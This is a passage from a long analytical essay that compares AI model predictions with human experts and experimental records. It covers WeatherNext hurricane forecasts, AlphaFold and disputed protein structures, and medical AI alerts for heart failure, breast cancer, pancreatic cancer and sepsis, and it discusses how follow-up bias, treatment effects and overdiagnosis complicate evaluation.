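WeatherNext has trouble predicting *rapid intensification*, an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's winds within 24 hours. Mark DeMaria's analysis of the 2025 storms, which Lowry cites, found that WeatherNext's ensemble was the best model for predicting these jumps two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range. The NHC scores such forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct predictions, missed events and false alarms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast scored higher than WeatherNext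 and every other model that forecasters could use in real time.

A learned model may also fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Melissa doesn't show whether WeatherNext has this weakness. The hurricane tied the record for the strongest in the Atlantic, but WeatherNext's members only had to predict Category 5 to be right, and earlier hurricanes such as Dorian had reached that. A better test would be to retrain the model without the strongest storms and have it forecast them. If its predicted winds leveled off near those of the strongest storm left in the data, a good record on ordinary hurricanes would be a poor reason to trust it over a forecaster who expected a new extreme.

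The starting snapshot can also cause problems in forecasts of extreme storms. ECMWF's *Newsletter #186* raises the question of whether Melissa was too small for ECMWF's system to properly use the many aircraft measurements. If so, WeatherNext would have started from a snapshot with the same problem.

Hogsett acknowledges that traditional models did better in some cases in 2025, but he doesn't name them. Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, is a more instructive example. WeatherNext had substantially smaller track errors than the official forecast or any other model, but its forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on a track further east, while the NHC's moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast was right about the track sooner and more consistent about the timing. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate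 an island might reasonably have preferred the official forecast despite its larger average error.

WeatherNext also keeps changing. In September 2025, shortly before Melissa, Google updated the part of the system that tracks hurricanes, and the 2026 version can produce up to 1,000 ensemble members instead of 50. These changes may well be improvements, but they mean that part of the record comes from earlier versions.

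### Scoring only the disagreements

None of these averages gives WeatherNext's disagreement accuracy. Over the 103 three-day track forecasts in the Atlantic, its average error was about 15 miles smaller than the official one. WeatherNext could have reached that average by being 15 miles closer every time, or by being 97 miles closer in 20 forecasts and 5 miles further off in the other 83. In the second case, it would have been closer in only 19% of the forecasts. But if the two predicted positions were only a few miles apart in those 83, hardly anyone would call that a disagreement, and WeatherNext would have been closer in every forecast that counted as one.

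An analyst could find out which of these is nearer the truth. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page provides the error of each official forecast through 2025, and Google has made WeatherNext's predictions public on its Weather Lab site. The calculation for tracks would go like this:

1. Match each official forecast with the WeatherNext forecast that was available when the forecaster was writing it.
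2. Measure the distance between the two predicted positions.
3. Keep only the pairs that are far enough apart to matter, such as 50 miles at three days. The analyst should choose this distance before looking at the results.
4. Count how often WeatherNext's position was closer to the best track.
5. Report the count for each storm as well as the total, because one long dispute can produce a dozen nearly identical forecasts.

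The same method would work for intensity, using a difference in knots instead of a distance. Analysts could then look for patterns, such as whether forecasters are usually right when they cite an aircraft measurement.

The count would still not be a pure test of the forecasters' judgment against the model's because, according to Lowry, the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A forecaster who believes WeatherNext's new track may therefore move the official track only halfway and wait for the next run. The count would include this as a disagreement, even though the forecaster believed the model.

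The official forecast also already reflects some of WeatherNext's output. Papin disagreed with Category 5 when he forecast 155 mph for Melissa, but he had put his number close to the model's average partly because of the model's record. To learn what forecasters would predict without WeatherNext, the NHC could ask them to write down a position and a wind speed before they look at its output. Their official forecasts could still use everything available, and the private ones would show how often the model is right when it contradicts a forecaster who hasn't seen its output.

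## Who is right when a predicted protein structure contradicts an experiment?

Researchers have found many mistakes in both predicted and experimental structures. Hurricane forecasters seldom have to ask whether the forecast or the record is wrong, because the official reconstruction of a storm's path typically moves its position by only a few miles. An experimental protein structure depends much more on human judgment. It is usually more accurate than a prediction that contradicts it if the measurements behind it are sharp, but if they are blurred, the prediction often exposes a mistake in the experimental structure.

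A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Each link in the chain, or *residue*, has a piece of backbone, which is much the same in every link, and a side chain that varies. The protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space. Biologists measure distances within it in ångströms (Å), or ten-millionths of a millimeter. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

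### How measurements become a structure

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and record the pattern of scattered waves. The pattern shows the strength of each wave but not its phase, meaning where its peaks fall relative to the other waves' peaks. Researchers need both to calculate a *density map*, a three-dimensional picture of where the protein's electrons are. *AlphaFold two years on* explains that they can recover the phases without further experiments by *molecular replacement*, but only if they already have a model that closely resembles the protein. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of the protein, photograph them with an electron microscope and combine the images into a density map.

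Someone then has to fit the chain into the map, usually with the help of software. How much judgment this takes depends on the map's resolution, which is roughly the size of the smallest detail it shows. Most side chains have recognizable shapes at 1.5 Å, but at 4 Å many are lumps, and it can be hard to tell which residue belongs where.

A third method, NMR spectroscopy, studies proteins in solution. Peaks in an NMR spectrum show which hydrogen atoms are close together, and a program looks for shapes that fit those distances. Before that, a person or another program has to decide which peaks are real.

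### A contest with hidden answers

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest held every two years. It uses protein structures that experimenters have just solved or are about to solve but haven't released, so competitors can't adjust their predictions to match a published answer. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, competitors typically receive only the amino acid sequences and have three weeks to send in their predictions. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its position in the experimental structure.

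Fowler and Williamson (2022) report in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. Only 5 of its 93 predictions scored below 70.

AlphaFold also gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted distances between that residue and its neighbors match the real ones. A score above 90 counts as very high confidence, but it doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. The score is also local, so two parts of a protein can both correctly score high even when AlphaFold places them wrongly relative to each other.

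### Structures that experimenters couldn't finish

Seven of the proteins submitted to CASP14 had no experimental structure because the experimenters had collected data but couldn't interpret them. The organizers sent the experimenters AlphaFold's predictions. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that four of the seven teams then solved their structures. For the other three, the data were apparently too poor. The experimenters wrote the accounts of their own proteins, and the AlphaFold team co-wrote the paper, but it also reports the three failures.

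One of the four was Af1503, a protein from a heat-loving microbe that Andrei Lupas's department had studied for years. It crystallized easily, but the crystals gave erratic data, and every attempt to recover the phases failed. The first attempt with AlphaFold's prediction failed too. AlphaFold had modeled a single copy of the protein, but two copies pair up in the crystal, which affects their shape. When the team tried again with only part of the prediction, molecular replacement worked, and they could trace the rest of the protein in the resulting map.

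A map calculated with phases from a prediction can end up resembling the prediction, but the team had left out most of the chain, and density for it appeared anyway. The map also contradicted AlphaFold in one place, where a loop wraps around a metal ion that the prediction didn't include. In FoxB, another of the solved proteins, AlphaFold correctly positioned the residues that hold two iron-containing heme groups, although it had no information about the hemes. More than 30 predictions from other programs had failed as starting points for FoxB, even though many had the right overall shape, so molecular replacement is a demanding test.

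These successes were not disputes, because nobody had proposed a rival structure. AlphaFold did contradict Osnat Herzberg's team, which had already solved part of a protein from a virus that infects *E. coli*. They disagreed about two nearby prolines. The link before a proline can take either of two forms, cis and trans. Herzberg's team had modeled the first link as cis and the second as trans, and AlphaFold predicted the reverse.

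The team went back to their density map, which had always contained an unexplained patch next to an isoleucine, one of the smaller side chains. When they switched the two prolines, 20 residues shifted two places along the chain, a larger tyrosine took the isoleucine's place, and the patch disappeared. Herzberg wrote to the organizers that "the predicted version is correct". The mistake dated from an earlier, blurrier map, in which an automated program had first traced the chain, so it may not have been purely human.

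In this case, evidence the team already had confirmed AlphaFold's prediction. They could see that the corrected chain fit better, so they didn't have to defer to AlphaFold.

### When the official answer was wrong

Another disagreement looked at first like one of AlphaFold's worst failures. For a bacterial protein labeled T1029, the best prediction from any group scored below 50 when compared with the official answer, an NMR structure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* that this structure agreed with the distances the experimenters had derived from their spectra, and that the standard validation report showed no serious problem.

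The spectra contained many peaks that were missing from the experimenters' list. When researchers reanalyzed the spectra and recalculated the structure, the result closely resembled AlphaFold's prediction. They used the prediction to guide the new analysis, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence that the prediction was right. But *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that the revised structure also agrees better than the original with other measurements, including how flexible different parts of the protein are. By Fowler and Williamson's flexibility test, about half of the contest's predictions for T1029 were more accurate than the original experimental structure.

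In another case from the same contest, though, the experiment was mostly right. The protein, T1027, is a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal. AlphaFold packed a helix from one end of the chain into the protein's core, where the NMR structure has a helix from the other end. Huang and colleagues compared both with the NMR peaks, using a score on which a perfect fit would be 1. The experimental models scored 0.64 to 0.68, and AlphaFold's best model scored 0.58. A few peaks fit only AlphaFold's version, however. The protein moves a lot, and it may occasionally take the shape AlphaFold predicted.

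Fowler and Williamson then applied their test to 904 human proteins with NMR structures. AlphaFold's structure was clearly better for 273 of them and the NMR structure for 22, so AlphaFold's was better in 93% of the clear-cut cases. That figure probably overstates AlphaFold's advantage, because an NMR entry contains a set of possible shapes and the researchers used the set's average score. When they used only the best shape in each set, AlphaFold's average lead shrank from 28 points to 2, on a scale of 200. AlphaFold had also been trained on published crystal structures that may have included some of the same proteins, so this wasn't a blind test.

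The cryo-EM structures that CASP uses to score predictions can also contain mistakes. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, adjusted the best predictions to fit the density maps and found that some regions then fit better than the official structures did. CASP still scores predictions against the experimenters' structures. In CASP16, 49 targets came from cryo-EM, 48 from crystallography and two from NMR, according to *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*. Errors in the experimental structures probably don't change the rankings much, because in CASP15 a ranking based on fit to the maps agreed well with the official scores.

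### Searching the archive for mistakes

AlphaFold could presumably correct other structures besides Herzberg's. Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues searched the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, for *register errors* (*Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, 2024). In a register error, the backbone follows roughly the right path, but a stretch of residues sits one or more places too far along it, like a shirt buttoned one hole off. These errors are hard to spot because the overall shape looks fine.

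Their program worked as follows:

1. It used AlphaFold 2 to predict which residues of a protein are close together.
2. It compared these pairs with the pairs that are close together in the published structure.
3. If a stretch of at least five residues matched better after a shift along the chain, it flagged a possible error and proposed the shift as a correction.
4. It dropped the flag if AlphaFold's confidence there was low or if the two structures had very different shapes.

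The researchers checked 16,662 entries with resolutions between 3 and 5 Å, and the program flagged 2,954 of them, or about 18%. After they removed duplicates, 4,606 possible errors remained. Two thirds were shifts of a single place, and the flagged stretches made up only 2.3% of all residues. The program flagged about 10% of entries at 3.0 Å and around 20% of those between 3.7 and 5 Å, as one would expect if the mistakes come from blurred maps.

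For 403 of the possible errors, someone had also published a crystal structure of the same protein at 2.5 Å or better. In 87% of these cases, the program found no error in the sharper structure. This is the best evidence that most of the possible errors are real, although AlphaFold may have seen many of the sharper structures during training.

The researchers also made the proposed corrections and found that about 80% of them improved the fit to the experimental data. This test is a bit lenient, because among the cryo-EM structures, the fit improved even in 67% of the cases where another program, which compares structures with the map, had found no sign of an error. That program often can't detect errors when a map is very blurred, so some of those corrections may still be right.

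A third check, using a program called checkMySequence that doesn't rely on AlphaFold, gave less support. It could have detected 1,556 of the suspected errors but found only 90. It too becomes less sensitive as maps get blurrier, so the errors it didn't flag may still be real. The 18% is best read as an estimate of how many entries are worth rechecking.

The search also can't show how often AlphaFold is right when it disagrees with a published structure. Its aim was to find mistakes in the published structures, and step 4 removed the places where AlphaFold was most likely to be wrong.

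### How often confident predictions miss

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) looked for AlphaFold's mistakes. They recalculated the density maps for 102 recent crystal structures with good data, starting from AlphaFold's predictions and not using the published structures. Any bias left in the maps should therefore favor AlphaFold. They then compared both the predictions and the published structures with the maps.

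The published structures fit the measurements much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions, partly because the experimenters had fitted their structures to these measurements, which AlphaFold never saw. Proteins are also flexible, so two correct structures of the same protein can differ. To allow for this, the researchers compared pairs of structures of the same protein from different types of crystal. The table shows how far apart matching points on the backbone were.

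| AlphaFold's confidence | Median difference from published structure | Differences over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Same protein in two types of crystal* | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is clearly informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But even among residues with very high confidence, one in ten was more than 2 Å off, twice the rate between two crystal structures of the same protein. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist working out how a drug fits into a pocket.

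Side chains, which often do the protein's chemical work, were also less reliable. Excluding low-confidence residues, 20% of AlphaFold's side chains differed substantially from the published ones. The map clearly ruled out a third of these. For one arginine, the average density was 2.8 where the experimenters had put the side chain and 0.1 where AlphaFold had put it, with an uncertainty of about 0.8, so the published position is almost certainly right. The map didn't clearly rule out the other two thirds, so some of them may be as good as the published ones.

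The sample favored AlphaFold in one respect, because AlphaFold had very high confidence in 86% of the residues, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

AlphaFold 2 also models a protein without the ions and small molecules it binds, which explains some of its errors. Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 can include them. Nobody appears to have published comparable error rates for these programs, so the 10% figure may not apply to them.

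### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. AlphaFold usually predicts one well and misses the other, so a confident prediction may contradict an experimenter who has correctly identified the second fold.

One crystal of human calcineurin contained two copies of the protein, one with the familiar fold and one with a new fold at the end of the chain. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues' program flagged the new fold as an error. Its proposed correction changed that copy to look like the other one, and the result fit the electron density worse. AlphaFold's prediction described the protein well in general but was wrong for that copy.

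Generating more predictions doesn't solve the problem. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) combined over 280,000 models from versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 and found that they predicted fold switching poorly. Some of the successes came from memorized training structures, so they are weak evidence of how AlphaFold would do on a new protein. Selecting predictions by confidence can make matters worse. *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes* tested 93 fold-switching proteins and found that selecting by AlphaFold 2's confidence scores tended to eliminate the second fold. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, newer programs still tend to return a single shape.

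Known fold switchers are rare, so this is a small exception to AlphaFold's record. But an experimenter with good data for an unexpected fold has something like Meehl's broken leg, a decisive fact the model didn't have.

### When the data are misread or missing

Rechecking the data settles a dispute only if researchers start from before the step where the mistake happened. The original T1029 structure agreed with the distances taken from its list of peaks, but that list was incomplete, so checking the structure against those distances again would have confirmed the wrong answer. Researchers had to look at the spectra to find the error.

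Sometimes the prediction and the experiment can both be right. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues' program flagged a stretch of the bacterial protein FimH in a crystal structure at 1.14 Å. Another structure, at 1.0 Å, has the arrangement that AlphaFold predicted. Both maps are sharp enough to be unambiguous. The stretch lies on the protein's surface, where it touches neighboring molecules, and the two crystals pack those neighbors differently, so the protein can apparently take either form.

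Many older disputes can't be checked against the original data. Of the 16,662 entries in the search, 3,783 (nearly a quarter) had no experimental data in the archive. Other structures of the same protein can still serve as evidence. For example, AlphaFold's prediction contradicted two crystal structures of a small protein that ticks use to stop blood from clotting, and no diffraction data are available for either. Two NMR structures agree with the crystal structures. AlphaFold is also suspected of being less accurate for proteins held together by several disulfide bonds, as this one is. Its prediction is therefore probably wrong, unless the protein can also take the predicted shape.

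AlphaFold's prediction for a bacterial flavoprotein differed from two published structures, one of them at 1.6 Å, at about six residues where the map was poor. Six years later, the same laboratory published further structures of the protein that have the arrangement AlphaFold predicts. A researcher who still has doubts about the tick protein's structure could likewise grow a new crystal.

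## What do slow and incomplete medical outcomes settle?

A doctor can't rerun the past five years of a patient's life to check a judgment, the way a researcher can grow another crystal to check a protein structure. Some alarms that doctors counted as false have turned out to be early signs of disease, though most remain false alarms. Often no one can tell whether doctors were wrong to dismiss a particular alarm, because the disease may take years to appear, nobody may look for it, or treatment may prevent it.

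### Heart alarms that came early

*Ejection fraction* is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A value above about 50–55% is normal, and 35% or less often precedes serious heart trouble, even in people who feel well. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that needs expensive equipment and a specialist. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is cheaper and far more common, but any signs it contains of a low ejection fraction may be too subtle for people to see.

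*Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on data from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. The network classified 85.7% of 52,870 other patients correctly. The clinic has licensed the technology to a company, and several members of the team may profit from it.

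The network flagged 10,544 people in the test, and 36.6% of them had a normal ejection fraction. The team suspected that some of these people's ejection fraction would fall later. Their patent application, *Ecg-based Cardiac Ejection-fraction Screening* (Attia, Friedman and colleagues, 2020), describes how they checked this by comparing flagged and unflagged patients who had a normal echocardiogram within two weeks of the ECG and another echocardiogram later.

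| | Flagged, but normal at the time | Not flagged, and normal |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a later echocardiogram | 1,335 | 11,515 |
| Median follow-up | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Later developed a low ejection fraction | 147 (11.0%) | 302 (2.6%) |
| Estimated share within ten years | 20.8% | 4.4% |

After adjustment for age and sex, the hazard ratio was 4.1 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). This means that at any given time, among patients who did not yet have the condition, flagged patients were developing it at about four times the rate of unflagged ones.

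Despite this result, the original alarms were still false positives in the strict sense. The network's task was to detect whether the ejection fraction was low that day, and the echocardiogram showed that it wasn't. A cardiologist who told one of these patients that his heart was pumping normally was right. The later illnesses support a different claim, that the ECG contained signs of future trouble.

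Other ECG models show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* studied patients with a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. LVSD, a weakness in the heart's pumping, later appeared in 38% of those with "false" alarms and 8.5% of those the model had correctly cleared. The median follow-up was only 117 days, so some of these hearts may already have been failing when the first scan looked normal. According to the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, people with a false alarm for low ejection fraction later developed heart failure at 3.9 to 24 times the rate of people with a negative result.

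An outcome can be much more common in one group than in another and still be rare in both. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* tested a model for heart failure in which the ejection fraction stays normal. Over a median of four years, 0.5% of the patients with false alarms died of heart disease or went to the hospital with heart failure, compared with 0.2% of those the model had correctly cleared. The figure was 2.5% among patients whose disease the model had missed, so a doctor had more reason to worry about them than about the patients with false alarms.

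Some researchers call people with a high predisposition to a disease they don't yet have "previvors". *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* uses the word in discussing Attia and colleagues' false alarms, and reports those patients' fourfold risk as fivefold. Attia's team estimated that about four in five of the flagged patients would not develop a low ejection fraction within ten years, although the word suggests that they will get the disease.

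### What 1,000 dismissed flags can show

Suppose doctors dismiss a model's flags on 1,000 patients, and 30 of those patients develop the disease within five years, compared with 10 of every 1,000 people without a flag. A supporter of the model can correctly say that the flagged patients were three times as likely to develop the disease, and the doctors can correctly say that 97% of the patients they sent home did not develop it in that time.

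Neither figure shows whether the doctors should have acted. Testing 1,000 people to help 30 may be worthwhile if a cheap yearly test would catch the disease early. But if the only useful test is a risky biopsy, about 32 people would undergo it without benefit for each person it could help.

The example also assumes that everyone came back for tests. In practice, people who fall ill are more likely to do so. If 300 of the 1,000 flagged patients come back, including all 30 who became ill, the disease rate among them is 10% instead of 3%. If 300 of the unflagged patients come back too, including all 10 who became ill, their rate is 3.3%, so flagged patients still appear to have three times the risk. But if only 100 unflagged patients come back, including those 10, their rate is also 10%, and the flag appears to have no predictive value.

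Attia and colleagues' study was probably closer to the case with equal return rates. The model flagged about 3,860 people in their test who had a normal ejection fraction. If the patients with a later echocardiogram all came from that test, about 35% of the flagged group and 30% of the unflagged group had one, so the fourfold ratio looks fairly reliable. The 11% is probably too high for flagged patients in general, since doctors mostly repeat the scan when they have a reason to. If nobody without a later scan developed the condition, the true figure was under 4%.

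### Mammogram scores years before a diagnosis

Breast screening records are more complete, because programs invite the same women every two years and Norwegian law requires doctors to report every cancer. For *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial AI program on old mammograms from 116,495 Norwegian women. All had attended three rounds in a row, and doctors had found no cancer after the first two. They then found it in 1,607 of the women, either at the third round or within two years of it. The program scored each breast from 0 to 100, and the table shows the averages.

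| | First round, 4–6 years before diagnosis | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast that developed cancer | 18.9 | 28.5 | 72.2 |
| The same woman's other breast | 9.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Women without cancer | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The most convincing evidence is the difference in scores between a woman's two breasts. Her age and genes are the same for both, so they can't explain why one scored twice as high as the other. The program was probably responding to something in the higher-scoring breast years before anyone found a cancer there.

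The program would still have been a poor predictor of later cancer. Half of the breasts that later developed cancer scored 4 or less in the first round. If the program had flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, it would have flagged 73 of the 1,607 women who later had cancer and 849 of the 114,888 who didn't in the first round. So 92% of the flagged women would have remained free of cancer throughout the study, and the program would have missed 95% of the later cancers. The study left out women whose cancer was found by the second round, so a first-round flag that radiologists dismissed was probably right somewhat more often than 8% of the time.

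Another measure of such a score is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen woman who gets cancer has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The program's AUC was 0.64 in the first round and 0.93 in the third. According to Gjesvik and colleagues, the first-round AUC is about the same as that of the risk calculators doctors already use, which rely on information such as family history.

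An early high AI score doesn't prove that the radiologists missed a cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. In 82 cases, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even though they were looking for it. The original readers had potentially missed the other 37 cancers.

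The alarms that stayed false also have a pattern. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, selected 120 mammograms that two AI models had both scored in the top 5%, from women who had no cancer in up to six years of follow-up. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications, small calcium deposits that are common in healthy breasts. None was on a mass with spiky edges, the most common feature among 120 cancers that the models had also scored highly. Two radiologists rated 93% of the false alarms as normal when they could compare them with the woman's earlier mammograms, and 58% when they could not. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which may have made them too confident but can't easily explain the difference between the two figures. An earlier mammogram shows whether a deposit has changed, which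 can give radiologists a specific, checkable reason to overrule a model.

Newer versions of these programs haven't improved equally on all cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening, the share stayed at about 45%. Many interval cancers may not be visible at screening, so there may be little room for improvement.

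### Pancreatic tumors on routine scans

Doctors can check an alarm about an existing tumor much sooner than one about future disease. They usually find pancreatic cancer too late to operate. PANDA, a program from the Chinese company Alibaba, looks for it in CT scans taken for other reasons and without the injected dye that makes tumors easier to see. Experts had long thought it impossible to find the cancer in such scans. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2023), by PANDA's developers, reports a test on 20,530 consecutive patients. PANDA found 92.9% of the pancreatic lesions, a category that includes harmless ones, and correctly cleared 99.9% of the patients without any.

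A hospital in Ningbo has since tried PANDA on ordinary patients. Qian (2025), in *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer*, reported six early cancers among 40,000 patients, including two cancers that were not visible in routine examinations. The New York Times' *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* later reported that the program had analyzed more than 180,000 scans and helped doctors find about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. Several of these scans had raised no concern until PANDA flagged them.

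Those cases are only the successes, in which the program noticed a tumor that doctors hadn't and further tests confirmed it. The Decoder reports that PANDA flagged 1,400 patients, of whom only about 300 needed follow-up. Cancer therefore turned up in about 8% of the patients who needed follow-up and in fewer than 2% of all those flagged. If PANDA wrongly flagged only 0.1% of patients, as in the developers' test, 180,000 scans would produce about 180 false alarms. Some of the other flags may have marked real lesions that doctors judged harmless.

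Judging the doctors depends on the roughly 1,100 flags they dismissed. Only about 10% of people with pancreatic cancer survive for five years, so tracking those patients for a few years would reveal most of the wrong dismissals.

Zhu Kelei, who heads the hospital's pancreatic department, told The New York Times, "I think you can 100% say AI saved their lives". Finding the tumors doesn't establish that, because the patients had come in with complaints such as bloating or nausea, and some might have been diagnosed in time anyway. Survival after diagnosis is also a misleading measure because of what epidemiologists call *lead-time bias*. If a patient would die in 2030 either way, she survives four years after a diagnosis in 2026 but only two after a diagnosis in 2028.

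### Sepsis alerts, and outcomes that treatment changes

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can develop within hours, so an alert about it should be easy to check. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the AUC as 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

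According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's model issued alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The researchers wrote that it "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". They counted a patient as missed if the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

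Epic disputed the finding that would have settled the question, partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

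Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, about twice the share for the old one. The new version is better, but a doctor who doubted one of its alerts would still usually have been right. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

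Even these figures are less reliable than they look, because treatment can prevent the outcome that would have proved an alert right. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 cases, the record will contain 10 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If they had ignored the model, it would contain 30 correct alerts. The manager in the pump example would have had the same problem if she had replaced pump 14 on day two.

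Treatment can also make the model look better than it is. If the model rates a patient as low risk, but a doctor gives him antibiotics anyway and he recovers, the model's prediction counts as correct even though he might have become very ill without them.

In the 2026 study, doctors' treatment decisions helped determine whether the model's alerts counted as correct. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture (a test for bacteria) and antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. If doctors dismissed an alert and never treated the patient, the alert counted as false no matter how ill the patient became. This weakens the evidence from dismissed alerts, which ought to be the clearest because the doctors didn't act on them.

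The definition can also make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which brings the patient closer to meeting the definition. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show what the rates would have been without alerts.

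### A randomized trial of breast screening

A randomized trial avoids much of this trouble because nobody has to know what would have happened to any particular patient. Researchers assign people to two groups by chance, treat the groups differently and compare the totals. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

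*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. Interval cancers are the main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
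| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and it did. It didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The program also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so a similar rate of interval cancers is a good result.

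The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret because of *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding such a cancer counts as a success for screening, but it can only harm the woman by leading to treatment she didn't need. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening.

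The extra cancers in the AI group may have been dangerous ones that radiologists found a round or two early, or they may have been harmless. Sensitivity can't distinguish these possibilities, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. If all the extra cancers were harmless, removing them from the count would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 76%.

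The panel believes that the extra cancers mostly represent a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes overdiagnosis less worrying but doesn't rule it out, since a slow cancer that would never have caused trouble can look dangerous at an early stage. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which supports the panel's view, although the numbers are small. Later screening rounds would be a better test. If AI support finds dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women later, and the two groups' totals should move closer together. If the gap remains, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

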